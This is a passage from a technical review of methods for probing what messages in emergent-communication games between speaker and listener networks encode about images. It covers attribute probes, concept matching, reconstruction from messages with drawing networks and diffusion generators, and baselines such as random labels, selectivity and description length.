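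Measuring information in bits avoids the problem and takes almost no extra computation. For each attribute, subtracting the listener's binary cross-entropy on test faces from the uncertainty in the labels gives the lower limit on information described earlier. Neither study reports this limit, but Fano's inequality gives weaker ones from the accuracies alone. For glasses, they are 0.04 bits when the speaker trained with 16 candidates and 0.23 bits when it trained with 1,024, provided that the accuracies were measured on new faces.

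### Simple readouts and few labels

Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, made the probe as weak as they could. They reasoned that a powerful probe with plenty of labels would do well even if the frozen network had passed on its input unchanged, so one could learn little about the code from its success.

Xu and colleagues trained pairs of speakers and listeners on the reconstruction variant of the game, using two image collections with known properties. One contains drawn figures that vary in shape, size, rotation and position. The other contains photographs of a robot arm holding an object, which vary in seven ways, including the object's colour. The pairs trained without labels on a tenth of each collection, and the test images showed combinations of properties absent from training. Xu and colleagues then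 froze the networks and trained linear models to predict each property, using only 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled images.

Linear models did poorly on the raw messages, as the researchers expected. They did well on the listener's internal state after it had processed the message, and consistently better than on the speaker's state before the message. With 100 or 500 labels for the drawn shapes, they also did better on the listener's state than on any representation from the two rival methods, which learn lists of continuous numbers.

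The listener computes this state from the message alone, so any attribute the linear model can predict from the state must be encoded in the message. The poor result on the raw strings shows only that the attributes are hard to read from them directly.

Unlike the attribute test, this method depends on the original listener, which learned the code together with the speaker, so it doesn't show how hard the code would be for a newcomer. It also provides little information about rare attributes, because every value of a property is equally common in these collections and no single answer is right most of the time. The reconstruction game, unlike the candidate game, gives the speaker a reason to convey every property.

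### Matching symbols to concepts one to one

None of these probes indicates which symbol stands for glasses. In *Concept-Best-Matching*, Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024) try to match symbols to concepts directly, without training another network. Their speaker describes a rule such as "red triangle", and the listener has to pick out all the objects that fit it. They then count how often each symbol occurs in messages about each concept, and an algorithm pairs symbols with concepts, at most one to one, to maximise the total count over the chosen pairs. To get a score of at most 1, they take the number of symbols or concepts in each example, whichever is larger, add these numbers up over all examples, and divide the total count by the sum.

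The pairing also identifies symbols that serve several concepts, symbols without a concept, and concepts without a symbol. These failures can reveal differences between codes that mutual information misses. In a game with 50 concepts, two kinds of speaker had almost the same chance-adjusted mutual information with the labels (0.72 and 0.74), but their matching scores were 0.38 and 0.73. The first used only 18 different symbols, so at least 32 concepts had none of their own.

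A low matching score doesn't mean that the attribute is missing from the messages. Suppose half of the faces wear glasses and the other half wear hats, and the speaker sends "4 9" for glasses and "9 4" for a hat. Both symbols occur in every message, so all four counts are equal and the score is 0.5. A speaker that picked one of the two strings at random would produce the same counts and also score 0.5. A new listener with an LSTM would get every face right with the first speaker and half of them right with the second.

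The method would also fit the CelebA game badly, because with 20 symbols and 40 attributes, at least half of the attributes would go unmatched whatever the speaker did. Carmeli and colleagues avoid this in their main experiments by allowing at least as many symbols as concepts.

They acknowledge that the method works only where someone has already labelled the data with a finite set of concepts. Omoto and Taniguchi object that anything a message encodes outside that list adds nothing to the score. They tried the method on MS-COCO photographs, using the collection's 80 object categories as concepts. For each photograph, they chose a similar-looking one and a dissimilar one whose messages were equally far from the first photograph's message. They then checked whether they could use the matched concepts to pick out the similar one. The method was right 68.8% of the time when the messages differed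 in one symbol and 55.3% when they differed in three, compared with 50% for guessing.

The attribute test also depends on a list. *CtD* (2026) still uses Concept-Best-Matching as one of five measures of whether a code builds complex meanings from simpler parts.

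## Can the image be rebuilt from the message?

In the reconstruction test, a new listener draws the image from the message and is scored on how close the drawing is to the original, so the test needs no list of properties. With ten-symbol messages about faces, the drawings are blurred, but most have the right sex and hair colour. Omoto and Taniguchi replaced the small drawing network with a large image generator, which turns messages into sharp photographs. These resemble the originals far more than they would by chance, but it is hard to tell how much of the detail comes from the messages and how much from the generator.

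### Drawing a face from ten symbols

An LSTM processes the message, and a drawing network enlarges the result in four rounds from a 4 × 4 grid to a 64 × 64 picture. In Chaabouni and colleagues' version, each round copies every cell into a 2 × 2 block and then applies a convolution, a filter that recalculates each cell from itself and its eight neighbours. A last convolution gives each cell red, green and blue values.

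The drawing is a list of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between these numbers and the corresponding numbers in the original. The new listener trains for 10,000 steps on batches of 128 faces, so it sees each training face only seven or eight times.

### Why the best drawing is blurred

Many different faces could get the same message. The listener has nothing but the message to go on, so it has to draw the same picture for all of them. Call that drawing c, let X be any of the pictures that get message m, and let μₘ be the average of those pictures. Expanding the square gives

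E‖X − c‖² = E‖X − μₘ‖² + ‖μₘ − c‖²

The cross term in the expansion vanishes because the differences between the pictures and their average themselves average to zero. The listener can't change E‖X − μₘ‖², which is the variance among the pictures that share the message. It can only reduce ‖μₘ − c‖², which is zero when c = μₘ. The best possible listener therefore draws the average of the pictures that share the message, and its remaining loss is the variance within messages.

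A toy example shows what this does to a picture. Suppose every picture has two pixels, the first showing hair and the second the background, each with a brightness from 0 to 10. There are four equally common pictures: A is (9, 2), B is (9, 8), C is (1, 2) and D is (1, 8).

| What the message conveys | Pictures that share a message | Best drawings | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, B, C and D | (5, 5) | 25 |
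| Whether the hair is light | A with B, C with D | (9, 5) and (1, 5) | 9 |
| Whether the background is light | A with C, B with D | (5, 2) and (5, 8) | 16 |
| Whether hair and background match | A with D, B with C | (5, 5) and (5, 5) | 25 |
| Which picture it is | None | All four originals | 0 |

When the message conveys light hair, the listener draws a background of brightness 5, which neither A nor B has. In a real photograph, the same averaging over thousands of pixels produces blur. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) describes this effect in image restoration, where the average of several valid images often isn't a valid image. Chaabouni and colleagues likewise expect their drawings to be blurry.

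The three codes in the middle of the table each convey exactly one bit, yet their losses are 9, 16 and 25. The losses differ because squared error depends on how much of the variation in brightness a message accounts for, not on how many bits it carries. The code that conveys whether hair and background match does no better than sending no message, although someone who could also see the hair could use it to work out the background. So a high loss doesn't show that a message carries no information. A real listener also adds error wherever it hasn't learned the right averages.

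With an empty message, the loss equals the total variance of the pictures, which is 25 in the example. Published scores have to be compared with that baseline. The hair code reduces the loss by 16, or 64%.

A listener could avoid blur by drawing one of the possible pictures at random. Given the message for light hair, it would draw A or B. Half of the time it would be exactly right, and the other half its background would be off by 6, for a squared error of 36. Its average loss would be 18, twice that of the blurred drawing. According to *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021), this factor of two holds generally for squared error. Blau and Michaeli prove that, for any measure of error, a method close to the limit of what is possible can make its pictures more accurate only by making them less realistic.

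### What the blurred faces keep

The table gives the final losses for CelebA faces. Lower is better, and "supervised" and "reinforcement" again describe how the original listener learned.

| Candidates in the speaker's own game | Chaabouni and colleagues, supervised | Vital and colleagues, supervised | Vital and colleagues, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2448 | 6094 | 6110 |
| 64 | 2419 | 5971 | 5930 |
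| 256 | 2355 | 5852 | 5710 |
| 1,024 | 2351 | 5814 | 5671 |

The first column can't be compared with the other two, because the loss depends on the units of the pixel values. Multiplying every pixel value by 1.55 would raise a loss of 2351 to about 5650 without any change in the messages. Vital and colleagues' drawing network ends in a function whose output lies between −1 and 1, and they describe that output as a picture standardised with the usual ImageNet constants. On that scale, black is about −2 and white is above 2. If they compared drawings and originals on this scale, the listener could not draw very dark or very bright areas, and part of the loss would remain no matter how much the messages conveyed.

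Within each column, speakers trained on harder games send messages that produce better drawings. For Chaabouni and colleagues, the loss falls by 97 between 16 and 1,024 candidates, several times the standard errors of about 15. Nearly all of that drop comes before 256 candidates, although new listeners' accuracy at finding the face rises by seven points between 256 and 1,024. The extra distinctions evidently involve either few pixels or details that averaging removes.

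Neither study reports the loss of a listener that always draws the average face. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether a fall from 2448 to 2351 is a small part of what the messages achieve or most of it. Calculating it would require no training, only averaging the training faces and comparing the result with the test faces.

Vital and colleagues' tests with hidden symbols can be used to roughly estimate the scale of their losses. The loss rises as more symbols are hidden. If every symbol were hidden, all speakers' messages would be identical and the best reconstruction would be the average face, so each row below should end at the same number.

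| Speaker's original listener and candidates | No symbols hidden | Chance 0.25 | Chance 0.5 | Chance 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 16 | 6094 | 6177 | 6291 | 6438 |
| Reinforcement, 16 | 6110 | 6145 | 6210 | 6331 |
| Supervised, 1,024 | 5814 | 5932 | 6102 | 6316 |
| Reinforcement, 1,024 | 5671 | 5734 | 5871 | 6108 |

Extending each row by one step, and assuming the increase grows by the same amount as last time, gives an estimate of about 6,450 to 6,620 for the average face's loss. Complete messages from the pairs in the last row would then reduce this loss by 12% to 14%, and messages from pairs that trained with 16 candidates would reduce it by 5% to 8%. These reductions are small, but the true ones would be larger if the network can't draw dark and bright areas.

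The estimate also makes the difference between the two kinds of original listener look larger. A loss of 5671 is only 2.5% lower than 5814, but relative to the average face, the messages of reinforcement-trained pairs account for about a fifth more variance. This difference is only about twice its standard error across ten training runs, so it is less certain than the same messages' 18-point advantage in the discrimination test.

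The drawings show more clearly than the losses which features survive. In Chaabouni and colleagues' examples, hair colour, sex and an open mouth mostly survive, while face orientation, skin tone and age mostly disappear. Glasses and head coverings appear in some drawings when the speaker trained with 1,024 candidates but are missing when it trained with 16. Vital and colleagues find nearly the same division. Sunglasses, hats, hair colour and sex tend to survive, while orientation, skin tone and age tend to disappear. Drawings of the same photograph sometimes differ in face shape or hair colour depending on whether the speaker's partner was supervised.

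Vital and colleagues suggest that the speakers leave out skin tone and orientation because these don't matter in the game. That is doubtful, since knowing which way a face is turned would help rule out distractors, much as hair colour does. Another possible cause is the frozen encoder. BYOL trains on recoloured and mirrored copies of each picture, so the encoder's output may contain little information about skin tone or whether a face is turned left or right. Drawing the faces directly from the encoder's output would test this, but neither study did this.

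A message can also encode a feature that is missing from the drawing. In the attribute test, Chaabouni and colleagues' messages removed up to two thirds of the errors about smiling, although the researchers judge from the drawings that the messages don't encode smiles well. A smile changes a small patch of pixels, in a slightly different place on each face, so drawing it reduces the loss very little, and the listener is unlikely to learn to do so in seven or eight passes through the data.

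### Replacing the drawing network with an image generator

In July 2026, Omoto and Taniguchi published EmCom-Diffusion, which avoids blur by using a generator already trained on photographs. They aim to measure "visual reflection", which they define as information about the picture that a decoder can recover from the message without the original speaker and listener.

The messages come from the speaker in the distractor experiment described earlier. That speaker trained on 118,287 photographs from MS-COCO and processes each one with DINOv2, a frozen encoder trained on pictures alone. Unlike a speaker with an LSTM, it chooses all eight symbols of a message at once, each from a vocabulary of 256.

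The generator is Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that turns written descriptions into pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, guided by the text at each step. To adapt it, Omoto and Taniguchi added noise to a compressed version of each training photograph and had the model estimate that noise, with the speaker's message in place of a caption. The noise is easier to estimate when the message contains information about the photograph. Fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps with 64 pictures each, or about five passes through the collection.

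The generator then drew one picture for each of 5,000 photographs outside the training set. The score is the average similarity between drawing and original:

score = (1/N) · Σᵢ s(G(mᵢ), xᵢ)

Here G(mᵢ) is the image generated from message mᵢ, xᵢ is the original, and s is the cosine similarity between the vectors an image encoder produces for the two. Squared error would be a poor measure for this generator, which produces one plausible image instead of an average and would incur the penalty described above.

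Omoto and Taniguchi compared four kinds of input: the speaker's messages, random strings of symbols, the same string for every picture, and human captions. They computed similarity with the encoders CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP with a different training loss. The last column gives CLIP's similarity between the drawing and a human caption of the original.

| Input to the generator | CLIP | DINOv2 | SigLIP | Match with caption |
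|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions | 0.726 | 0.438 | 0.730 | 0.313 |
| Speaker's messages | 0.638 | 0.247 | 0.642 | 0.217 |
| Random strings | 0.485 | 0.022 | 0.493 | 0.153 |
| One fixed string | 0.492 | 0.031 | 0.499 | 0.153 |

The speaker's messages reach a CLIP similarity of 0.638, but random strings, which carry no information about the picture, score 0.49. With DINOv2, random strings score almost zero. On a scale where random strings are 0% and captions are 100%, the messages score 63% with CLIP and SigLIP and 54% with DINOv2. They score 40% on the match with captions, so they preserve less of what people write about a picture than of what makes it look similar to these encoders.

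Human captions are a reference point, not an upper limit. The generator had learned to draw from written English before this experiment, whereas it had five passes to learn the speaker's symbols. According to the settings, fine-tuning on captions adjusted the generator's own weights, while fine-tuning on the speaker's messages apparently adjusted only the list of numbers that represents each symbol. If so, the generator had to treat the 256 symbols as new words in its existing language, and it may have been unable to use some of the messages' content.

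The generator starts from random noise, so the same message gives a different picture each time. To check whether this drove the results, Omoto and Taniguchi generated eight pictures for each of 1,000 inputs and measured the distances between them with CLIP. Pictures from the same speaker message were 0.259 apart on average, while pictures from different messages were 0.333 apart. For random strings, the distances were 0.312 for the same string and 0.224 for different strings, so the starting noise affected the picture more than the string did.

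### Picking out the similar photograph

Omoto and Taniguchi also tested whether the redrawn pictures capture something that other measures miss. They took a photograph as an anchor and chose two others, one that looked similar to it (a CLIP similarity above 0.7, which only about 1% of pairs reach) and one that didn't. Their method redraws the anchor from its message and chooses whichever of the two is closer to the redrawn picture according to DINOv2. Guessing would be right half the time.

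In one comparison, the rival method used a network that learned to translate messages into English captions, then chose whichever of two photographs had human captions that better matched the translation. Omoto and Taniguchi then limited how much the two photographs could differ in how similar their captions were to the anchor's. The smaller the difference allowed, the less the captions alone help to tell the photographs apart.

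| Permitted difference in caption similarity | Redrawn picture | Translation into captions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 70.8% | 73.6% |
| 0.10 | 65.5% | 63.7% |
| 0.05 | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| 0.02 | 63.3% | 55.4% |

Each row is based on 10,000 trios of photographs, with a margin of error of about one point. Translation does slightly better under the loosest control and much worse under the tightest. Omoto and Taniguchi conclude that its success comes largely from the captions. Their conclusion is fair, but the design almost guarantees this result, because translation chooses by comparing captions and the control selects exactly the cases where comparing captions gives no clear answer. No corresponding control made the two photographs equally similar to the anchor as images, since the test would then have had no right answer.

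The comparison does show that the messages contain some visual content that captions don't distinguish. Among pairs of photographs whose captions had a similarity of at least 0.70, 72.1% did not look similar by the CLIP standard. When the captions were nearly tied, the redrawn picture still gave the right answer in 63.3% of cases.

The earlier comparison with Concept-Best-Matching used photographs whose messages differ from the anchor's in the same number of symbols. A method that only counts differing symbols, such as topographic similarity, can't separate them, so it scores 50% by construction. This doesn't show that counting is useless, because photographs with closer messages were more likely to look similar. Of the pairs whose messages differed in one symbol, 18.5% looked similar, compared with 3.7% of those that differed in three and about 1% of all pairs.

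The redrawn picture was right 77.7% of the time when the messages differed in one symbol, 78.0% with two and 79.5% with three, whereas Concept-Best-Matching got worse as more symbols differed. So it matters which symbols differ as well as how many, and the 80 object categories don't fully capture that difference. Omoto and Taniguchi add that their score, unlike accuracy in the game, doesn't depend on the distractors, although it does depend on the generator and encoder.

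### How much does the generator invent?

A generator trained on millions of photographs will produce a convincing image from almost any input. Omoto and Taniguchi acknowledge that even random strings rarely produced badly malformed images. A generated image may therefore include details that the message didn't convey, such as a kitchen window or a second dog. Some of these details will match the original image anyway, because kitchens often have windows.

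Neuroscientists had the same problem when they began using such generators to reconstruct what people see from their brain activity. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two of these methods. Both gave good results on the collection of scans their developers had used, where the test pictures resemble the training pictures. On another collection, designed so that the training and test sets don't share categories, the reconstructions looked realistic but were much less accurate. Even simple geometric shapes were reconstructed as realistic scenes.

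Shirakawa and colleagues then scrambled the brain data so that it had no connection with the pictures. With one of the methods, they still got convincing results by generating five pictures each time and keeping the one closest to the original, as the method's developers had done. They conclude that the realistic reconstructions may mostly combine recognition of a familiar category with invention by the generator. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) distinguishes in general between a reconstruction that looks plausible and one that carries information from its source.

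EmCom-Diffusion avoids the worst of this by drawing one picture per message rather than selecting the best of several. Omoto and Taniguchi use random strings and the fixed string to separate the generator's contribution from that of the messages, the same kind of control that scrambled brain data provided. Whatever the generator draws regardless of its input also raises the scores of these baselines. The generator receives nothing about a new photograph except the message, so the difference between 0.638 and 0.49 has to come from the message.

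The baselines can't show how detailed that contribution is. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of brain reconstruction, explains that as the signal weakens, the output turns into a typical picture of the category the system inferred. Such a picture can still score well with CLIP and similar encoders. If a message conveyed only the category "baseball game", the generator would add a green field, a batter and a crowd, and the result would resemble most photographs of baseball. It would score far above an image generated from a random string.

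The experiments with trios don't rule this out. Omoto and Taniguchi describe their standard for "similar" as about as strict as requiring two photographs to share their main kind of object, so a redrawn picture of the right category would often be enough to choose correctly. A stricter control would swap messages between photographs of the same category, or give the generator only the category's name. If the speaker's own messages still scored higher, they would have to carry detail beyond the category. A second check could use photographs from categories left out of the fine-tuning, like the check that exposed the problem with the brain reconstructions.

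Omoto and Taniguchi prefer a generator to trained encoders, which can learn to ignore whatever the messages lack. The final score does use encoders to compare two pictures, but these encoders never train on the messages, so they can't adapt to what is missing.

### What the similarity encoders notice

Frozen encoders still have biases, which affect the score. Omoto and Taniguchi mention that CLIP favours prominent objects in the foreground. In an example from *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), "dog" was among the main concepts in CLIP's description of a picture when the dog was at the centre, but not when it was moved to the edge. If a speaker's message conveyed a small dog in the corner, CLIP might give the generated image the same score whether or not it included the dog.

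They use three encoders trained in different ways, and all three rank captions first, then the speaker's messages, then the two uninformative baselines. The main result is therefore very unlikely to be an accident of CLIP. But these inputs differ widely in quality, so the agreement gives little assurance that the encoders would also agree about two speakers whose messages are nearly equally good, which is the comparison researchers would most often want to make.

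DINOv2 shows a large gap between messages and random strings, which Omoto and Taniguchi take as evidence of real visual content because DINOv2 learned without any text. But the speaker received its photographs through the same DINOv2 model, so it could only send what that model preserves, and the model is likely to capture the same features when it scores the messages. SigLIP and CLIP are more independent checks, and both still put the messages well above the baselines.

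### Which content survived?

A single similarity score doesn't show which features of a picture the messages convey. Two speakers could both score 0.638, one by conveying which objects are present and the other by conveying colours and layout. Omoto and Taniguchi list this among their limitations, and they suggest tracing parts of the generated image to individual symbols and controlling the generator's inputs more finely. They also note that the score depends on the particular fine-tuned generator as well as the messages, and that they have tried only one kind of game and one collection of photographs.

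Sharp pictures make it easy to judge a message's content by eye, which is risky when the generator supplies so many details. One safeguard would be to draw many pictures from the same message and look for what stays constant, since invented details should vary with the starting noise. The eight drawings per message could be used this way, although a detail that the generator always adds, such as grass under a baseball player, would stay constant too. Even a feature that passes this check would be part of the message only as the generator has learned to interpret it. Denamganaï's proof about relabelled explanations also applies here, because the score would stay the same if the symbols were consistently swapped and the generator were trained on the swapped messages.

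## What must a probe's score be compared with?

A probe's raw score reflects both the information in the messages and what the probe could achieve without them. A listener that ignores its message still gets about 81% of the CelebA attributes right, and pictures generated from random strings still reach a CLIP similarity of 0.49. To find out what the speaker contributed, researchers need to repeat the test with one thing changed and compare the scores. Four such changes cover most of the possible problems.

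| What the researcher replaces | What the new score measures | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The messages, with one constant string or random strings | What the probe achieves with no information about the picture | Crediting the messages with common answers or a generator's habits |
| The labels, with random ones | How much the probe can memorise | Taking memory for a regularity in the code |
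| The trained speaker, with an untrained one behind the same encoder | What the encoder supplies before any game | Crediting the game with the encoder's work |
| The message, with the encoder's output | How much the speaker had to work with | Attributing to the speaker a loss that occurred in the encoder |

### Messages without content

If every image gets the same string, the probe can learn only how common each label is. Its best cross-entropy is H(P), the uncertainty in the labels, and its best accuracy is the share of the most common label. Random strings carry just as little information, but the probe may do worse with them because it can fit the training strings to their labels and then make overconfident predictions for new images. The better of the two scores is the safer baseline.

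With an image generator, the two floors, random strings and a fixed string, can score very differently. Omoto and Taniguchi also report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a whole collection of drawings differs from the collection of originals, so lower is better. Captions score 25.6, the speaker's messages 29.0, random strings 50.2 and the fixed string 115.8. Neither floor contains information about a particular photograph, so the 66-point difference between them must arise because the fixed string produces much less varied drawings. A score for a whole collection can therefore improve without any message matching its picture.

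A stricter baseline would pair the speaker's messages with the wrong pictures. This keeps the frequency of every symbol and string and removes only the link to the picture. Vital and colleagues could get a constant-message baseline from their set-up by raising the probability of hiding a symbol from 0.75 to 1.

### Random labels

A powerful probe may score well because it has memorised answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. They also built a control task, which gives each word in the vocabulary one random tag wherever it appears. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the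 real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one memorises random tags nearly as well. Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the order. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

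The method is still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a control task in the same way, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

The random-tag control doesn't carry over directly to messages. A probe can learn random tags because words recur, so a tag memorised in training is useful again in the test. If every image gets its own ten-symbol message, memorising a message's random label doesn't help with new images, and the control score falls to chance. A control for messages therefore has to assign its random labels to something that recurs.

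*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning succeed when researchers patch them in elsewhere. Earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. The paper therefore compares its probes with two controls. One gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, measured as the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5.

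Researchers could also shuffle the class labels among images whose messages start with the same symbol, to test whether the other nine symbols add any information about class.

### Why only new images count

Pimentel and colleagues describe a probe with no learned weights that solves control tasks perfectly wherever memory is enough. It looks up the label it saw with a given word in training and, for a new word, gives the most common label. Applied to messages that are all different, this lookup probe gets every training image right. On new images its accuracy is

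1 − u · e

where u is the share of test messages that never occurred in training and e is the error rate of always giving the most common label. If all test messages are new, u is 1 and the accuracy is exactly the floor. A score above the floor on new images therefore requires either repeated strings or a regularity that different strings share. Running the lookup probe alongside the real one would separate these two cases. None of the three main studies reports how many test messages also occur in training.

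Scores on held-out images can still be inflated if researchers also use those images to make choices about the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiments but reported accuracy on a separate test set, because the original scores came from the data used to decide when to stop training.

Random labels could also test whether memorisation explains the 44% accuracy on identities that Chaabouni and colleagues report. A researcher could shuffle the identities across the training photographs, train new listeners in the same way and score them on the same set of images. If these listeners did far better than guessing, that set must include training photographs.

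### An untrained speaker

An untrained speaker has random weights, but it may still send similar messages for photographs with similar encodings. If a new listener can predict the photographs' classes from these messages, training in the game can't be the reason.

Voita and Titov point out that, in language research, probe accuracy is not clearly higher for trained networks than for randomly initialised ones, and that earlier researchers had to limit the probe's training data to see a difference.

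Any information in an untrained speaker's messages is really there, so its score isn't a floor in the same sense as a constant message's. The untrained speaker is the right comparison for a claim about training, such as "the game taught the speaker to convey glasses". Training might also rearrange the encoder's output so much that new listeners find class harder to learn from the trained speaker's messages than from the untrained one's.

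### The image features themselves

A message can't contain more information about a picture than the encoder's output does, so a probe trained on that output gives a ceiling. This probe is easy to match to the existing ones. The message reader uses about 1.1 million weights to turn ten symbols into 512 numbers, and a linear layer from the encoder's 2,048 numbers to 512 has about 1.05 million. Both produce 512 numbers, so the same head can follow either one.

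Chaabouni and colleagues mention a different reference point, an autoencoder trained end to end on the images. They say their drawn faces are much worse than those it would produce, but they report no figure. That comparison would also reflect information lost in the frozen encoder, because an autoencoder learns its own way of processing pixels.

A measured ceiling can be too low because it is the score of a real probe, not a theoretical maximum. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model whose representation of a word reflects the whole sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers. BERT's representation identifies the word, so in theory it can't carry less information about part of speech than fastText's. But in six of eleven languages, the probes recovered less from BERT, even though the researchers trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the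 best. In Basque, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech remained with BERT and 0.29 with fastText.

### Simple or powerful probes

If a representation preserves its whole input, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it, so the probe's success is little evidence of how the network organises information. Hewitt and Liang therefore recommend selective probes, which do well on the real task and badly on a control task with randomly assigned labels.

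Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between a probe learning the task and finding the information, since no probe can predict a property of new inputs from a representation that carries no information about that property. They also see no reason to penalise probes for memorising, as choosing them for selectivity does, because memorisation is part of knowing a language.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a further problem with selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on real and random labels. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The researchers question the assumption that a representation can't help with random labels. A representation that identifies the word does help,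 because the random tag depends only on the word.

The two sides are largely answering different questions. The best available probe is the right choice for testing whether the information is present, since a weak one can only underestimate how much there is.

Pimentel and colleagues add that asking what a representation encodes is nearly meaningless for a model like BERT. If every sentence gets a unique representation, the representation contains everything the sentence does, and a perfect probe would measure only facts about language. This objection is weaker for messages, because a string of ten symbols holds at most 43 bits, far less than a photograph. The speaker must therefore discard some information, and it is worth asking what.

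If the question is whether information is easy to learn from the messages, the probe has to be limited, and the limits should be the same for every speaker. A low score, such as the 1% for identities in Vital and colleagues' study, then measures what a listener learns within a given training budget. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease matters but warn that it is hard to define and that counting a probe's layers is not enough.

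### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov define ease of extraction by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. This number, the description length, counts bits for the probe as well as for its mistakes, so a probe that needs many examples or many weights gets a longer description even if its final accuracy is high.

Their simpler version, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. The first block takes log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of classes, because no probe exists yet. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block. Each label in that block takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave it.

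In the invented example below, 1,000 messages each have a yes/no label. One speaker uses an orderly code and another a scrambled one.

| Labels sent | Training data for the probe | Bits per label, orderly code | Bits per label, scrambled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | First 100 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | First 200 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 401–1,000 | First 400 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
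| Total | | 290 bits | 430 bits |

Encoding the labels without the messages would take 1,000 bits. Both probes reach the same final score, but the orderly code has a much shorter description because the probe learns it from fewer examples.

Voita and Titov trained a probe with two hidden layers on ELMo's first layer, and it scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The description lengths differed far more, at 85 kilobits for real tags and 470 for random ones. On the layer below, which represents each word without its sentence, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. The real tags still had the shorter description, at 163 kilobits against 267. Description length also stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy did not.

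The learning curves in ETL plot accuracy against training steps, and the listener sees the same messages many times, so they don't measure description length, although they look similar to curves that do. To get a description length, researchers would train new listeners on growing portions of the messages. Voita and Titov's portions run from 0.1% to 50% of the data, roughly doubling each time. They add up to about 100%, so if training time is proportional to the amount of data, the procedure takes about as long as one more full run.

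Pimentel and colleagues name one possible earlier definition of ease, from a 2020 paper by Yilun Xu and others on usable information. It keeps the formula for mutual information but allows only probes from a chosen family V, such as all linear classifiers:

I_V(M → P) = H_V(P) − H_V(P | M)

H_V(P | M) is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in V can reach with the message, and H_V(P) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible probe, the difference between them is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, processing can increase usable information, though it can never increase mutual information. This fits the earlier finding that linear models predict attributes better from the state a listener computes from a message than from the message itself. A limited probe could also score higher on a message than on the encoder's output, because the message could present a property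 more simply than those 2,048 numbers do.

### Putting scores on one scale

With a floor and a ceiling, a score can be rescaled:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A result of 0 means the probe got nothing useful from the messages, and 1 means the probe did as well as the reference probe. The formula also works for losses and distances, where lower is better. The table applies the formula to published scores. The face rows use messages from Chaabouni and colleagues' speakers, the class row uses messages from Vital and colleagues' reinforcement-trained pairs, and the last row uses Omoto and Taniguchi's messages.

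| Test | Floor | Score | Ceiling | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Male" label, 16 candidates | 58.1% | 93.2% | 98.8% | 86% |
| Eyeglasses, 16 candidates | 93.5% | 94.5% | 99.7% | 16% |
| Eyeglasses, 1,024 candidates | 93.5% | 98.5% | 99.7% | 81% |
| ImageNet class, 1,024 candidates | 0.1% | 14% | 74.3% | 19% |
| Redrawn picture, CLIP distance from the original, eight drawings each | 0.427 | 0.273 | 0.215 | 73% |

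For the speakers trained with 16 candidates, the raw score is higher for glasses than for "male", but the messages supply 16% of the possible improvement for glasses and 86% for "male".

The ceilings here only approximate the best possible score. The ceiling for faces is a network trained on the photographs themselves, the one for classes is a linear classifier on BYOL features, and the one for redrawn pictures is a generator that receives human captions. The listeners beat the face network on "big lips", so their rescaled score would exceed 100%, which shows that this ceiling is too low.

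Rescaling also magnifies errors when the floor and ceiling are close. Chaabouni and colleagues give a margin of 0.76 points for glasses with 1,024 candidates. The floor and ceiling are 6.2 points apart, so the margin on the rescaled score is about 12 points.

The rescaled accuracy of 19% for ImageNet classes also doesn't mean that the messages carry 19% of the information about class in the encoder's output. Estimating that share would require dividing the lower limit on the messages' information in bits, H(P) − H_q(P | M), by the same limit for the encoder's output. Even this ratio could be too high or too low, because both numbers are lower limits.

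### Which comparisons the studies made

| Comparison | Chaabouni and colleagues | Vital and colleagues | Omoto and Taniguchi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant or random messages | No | No | Both |
| Random labels | No | No | No |
| Untrained speaker, same encoder | No | No | No |
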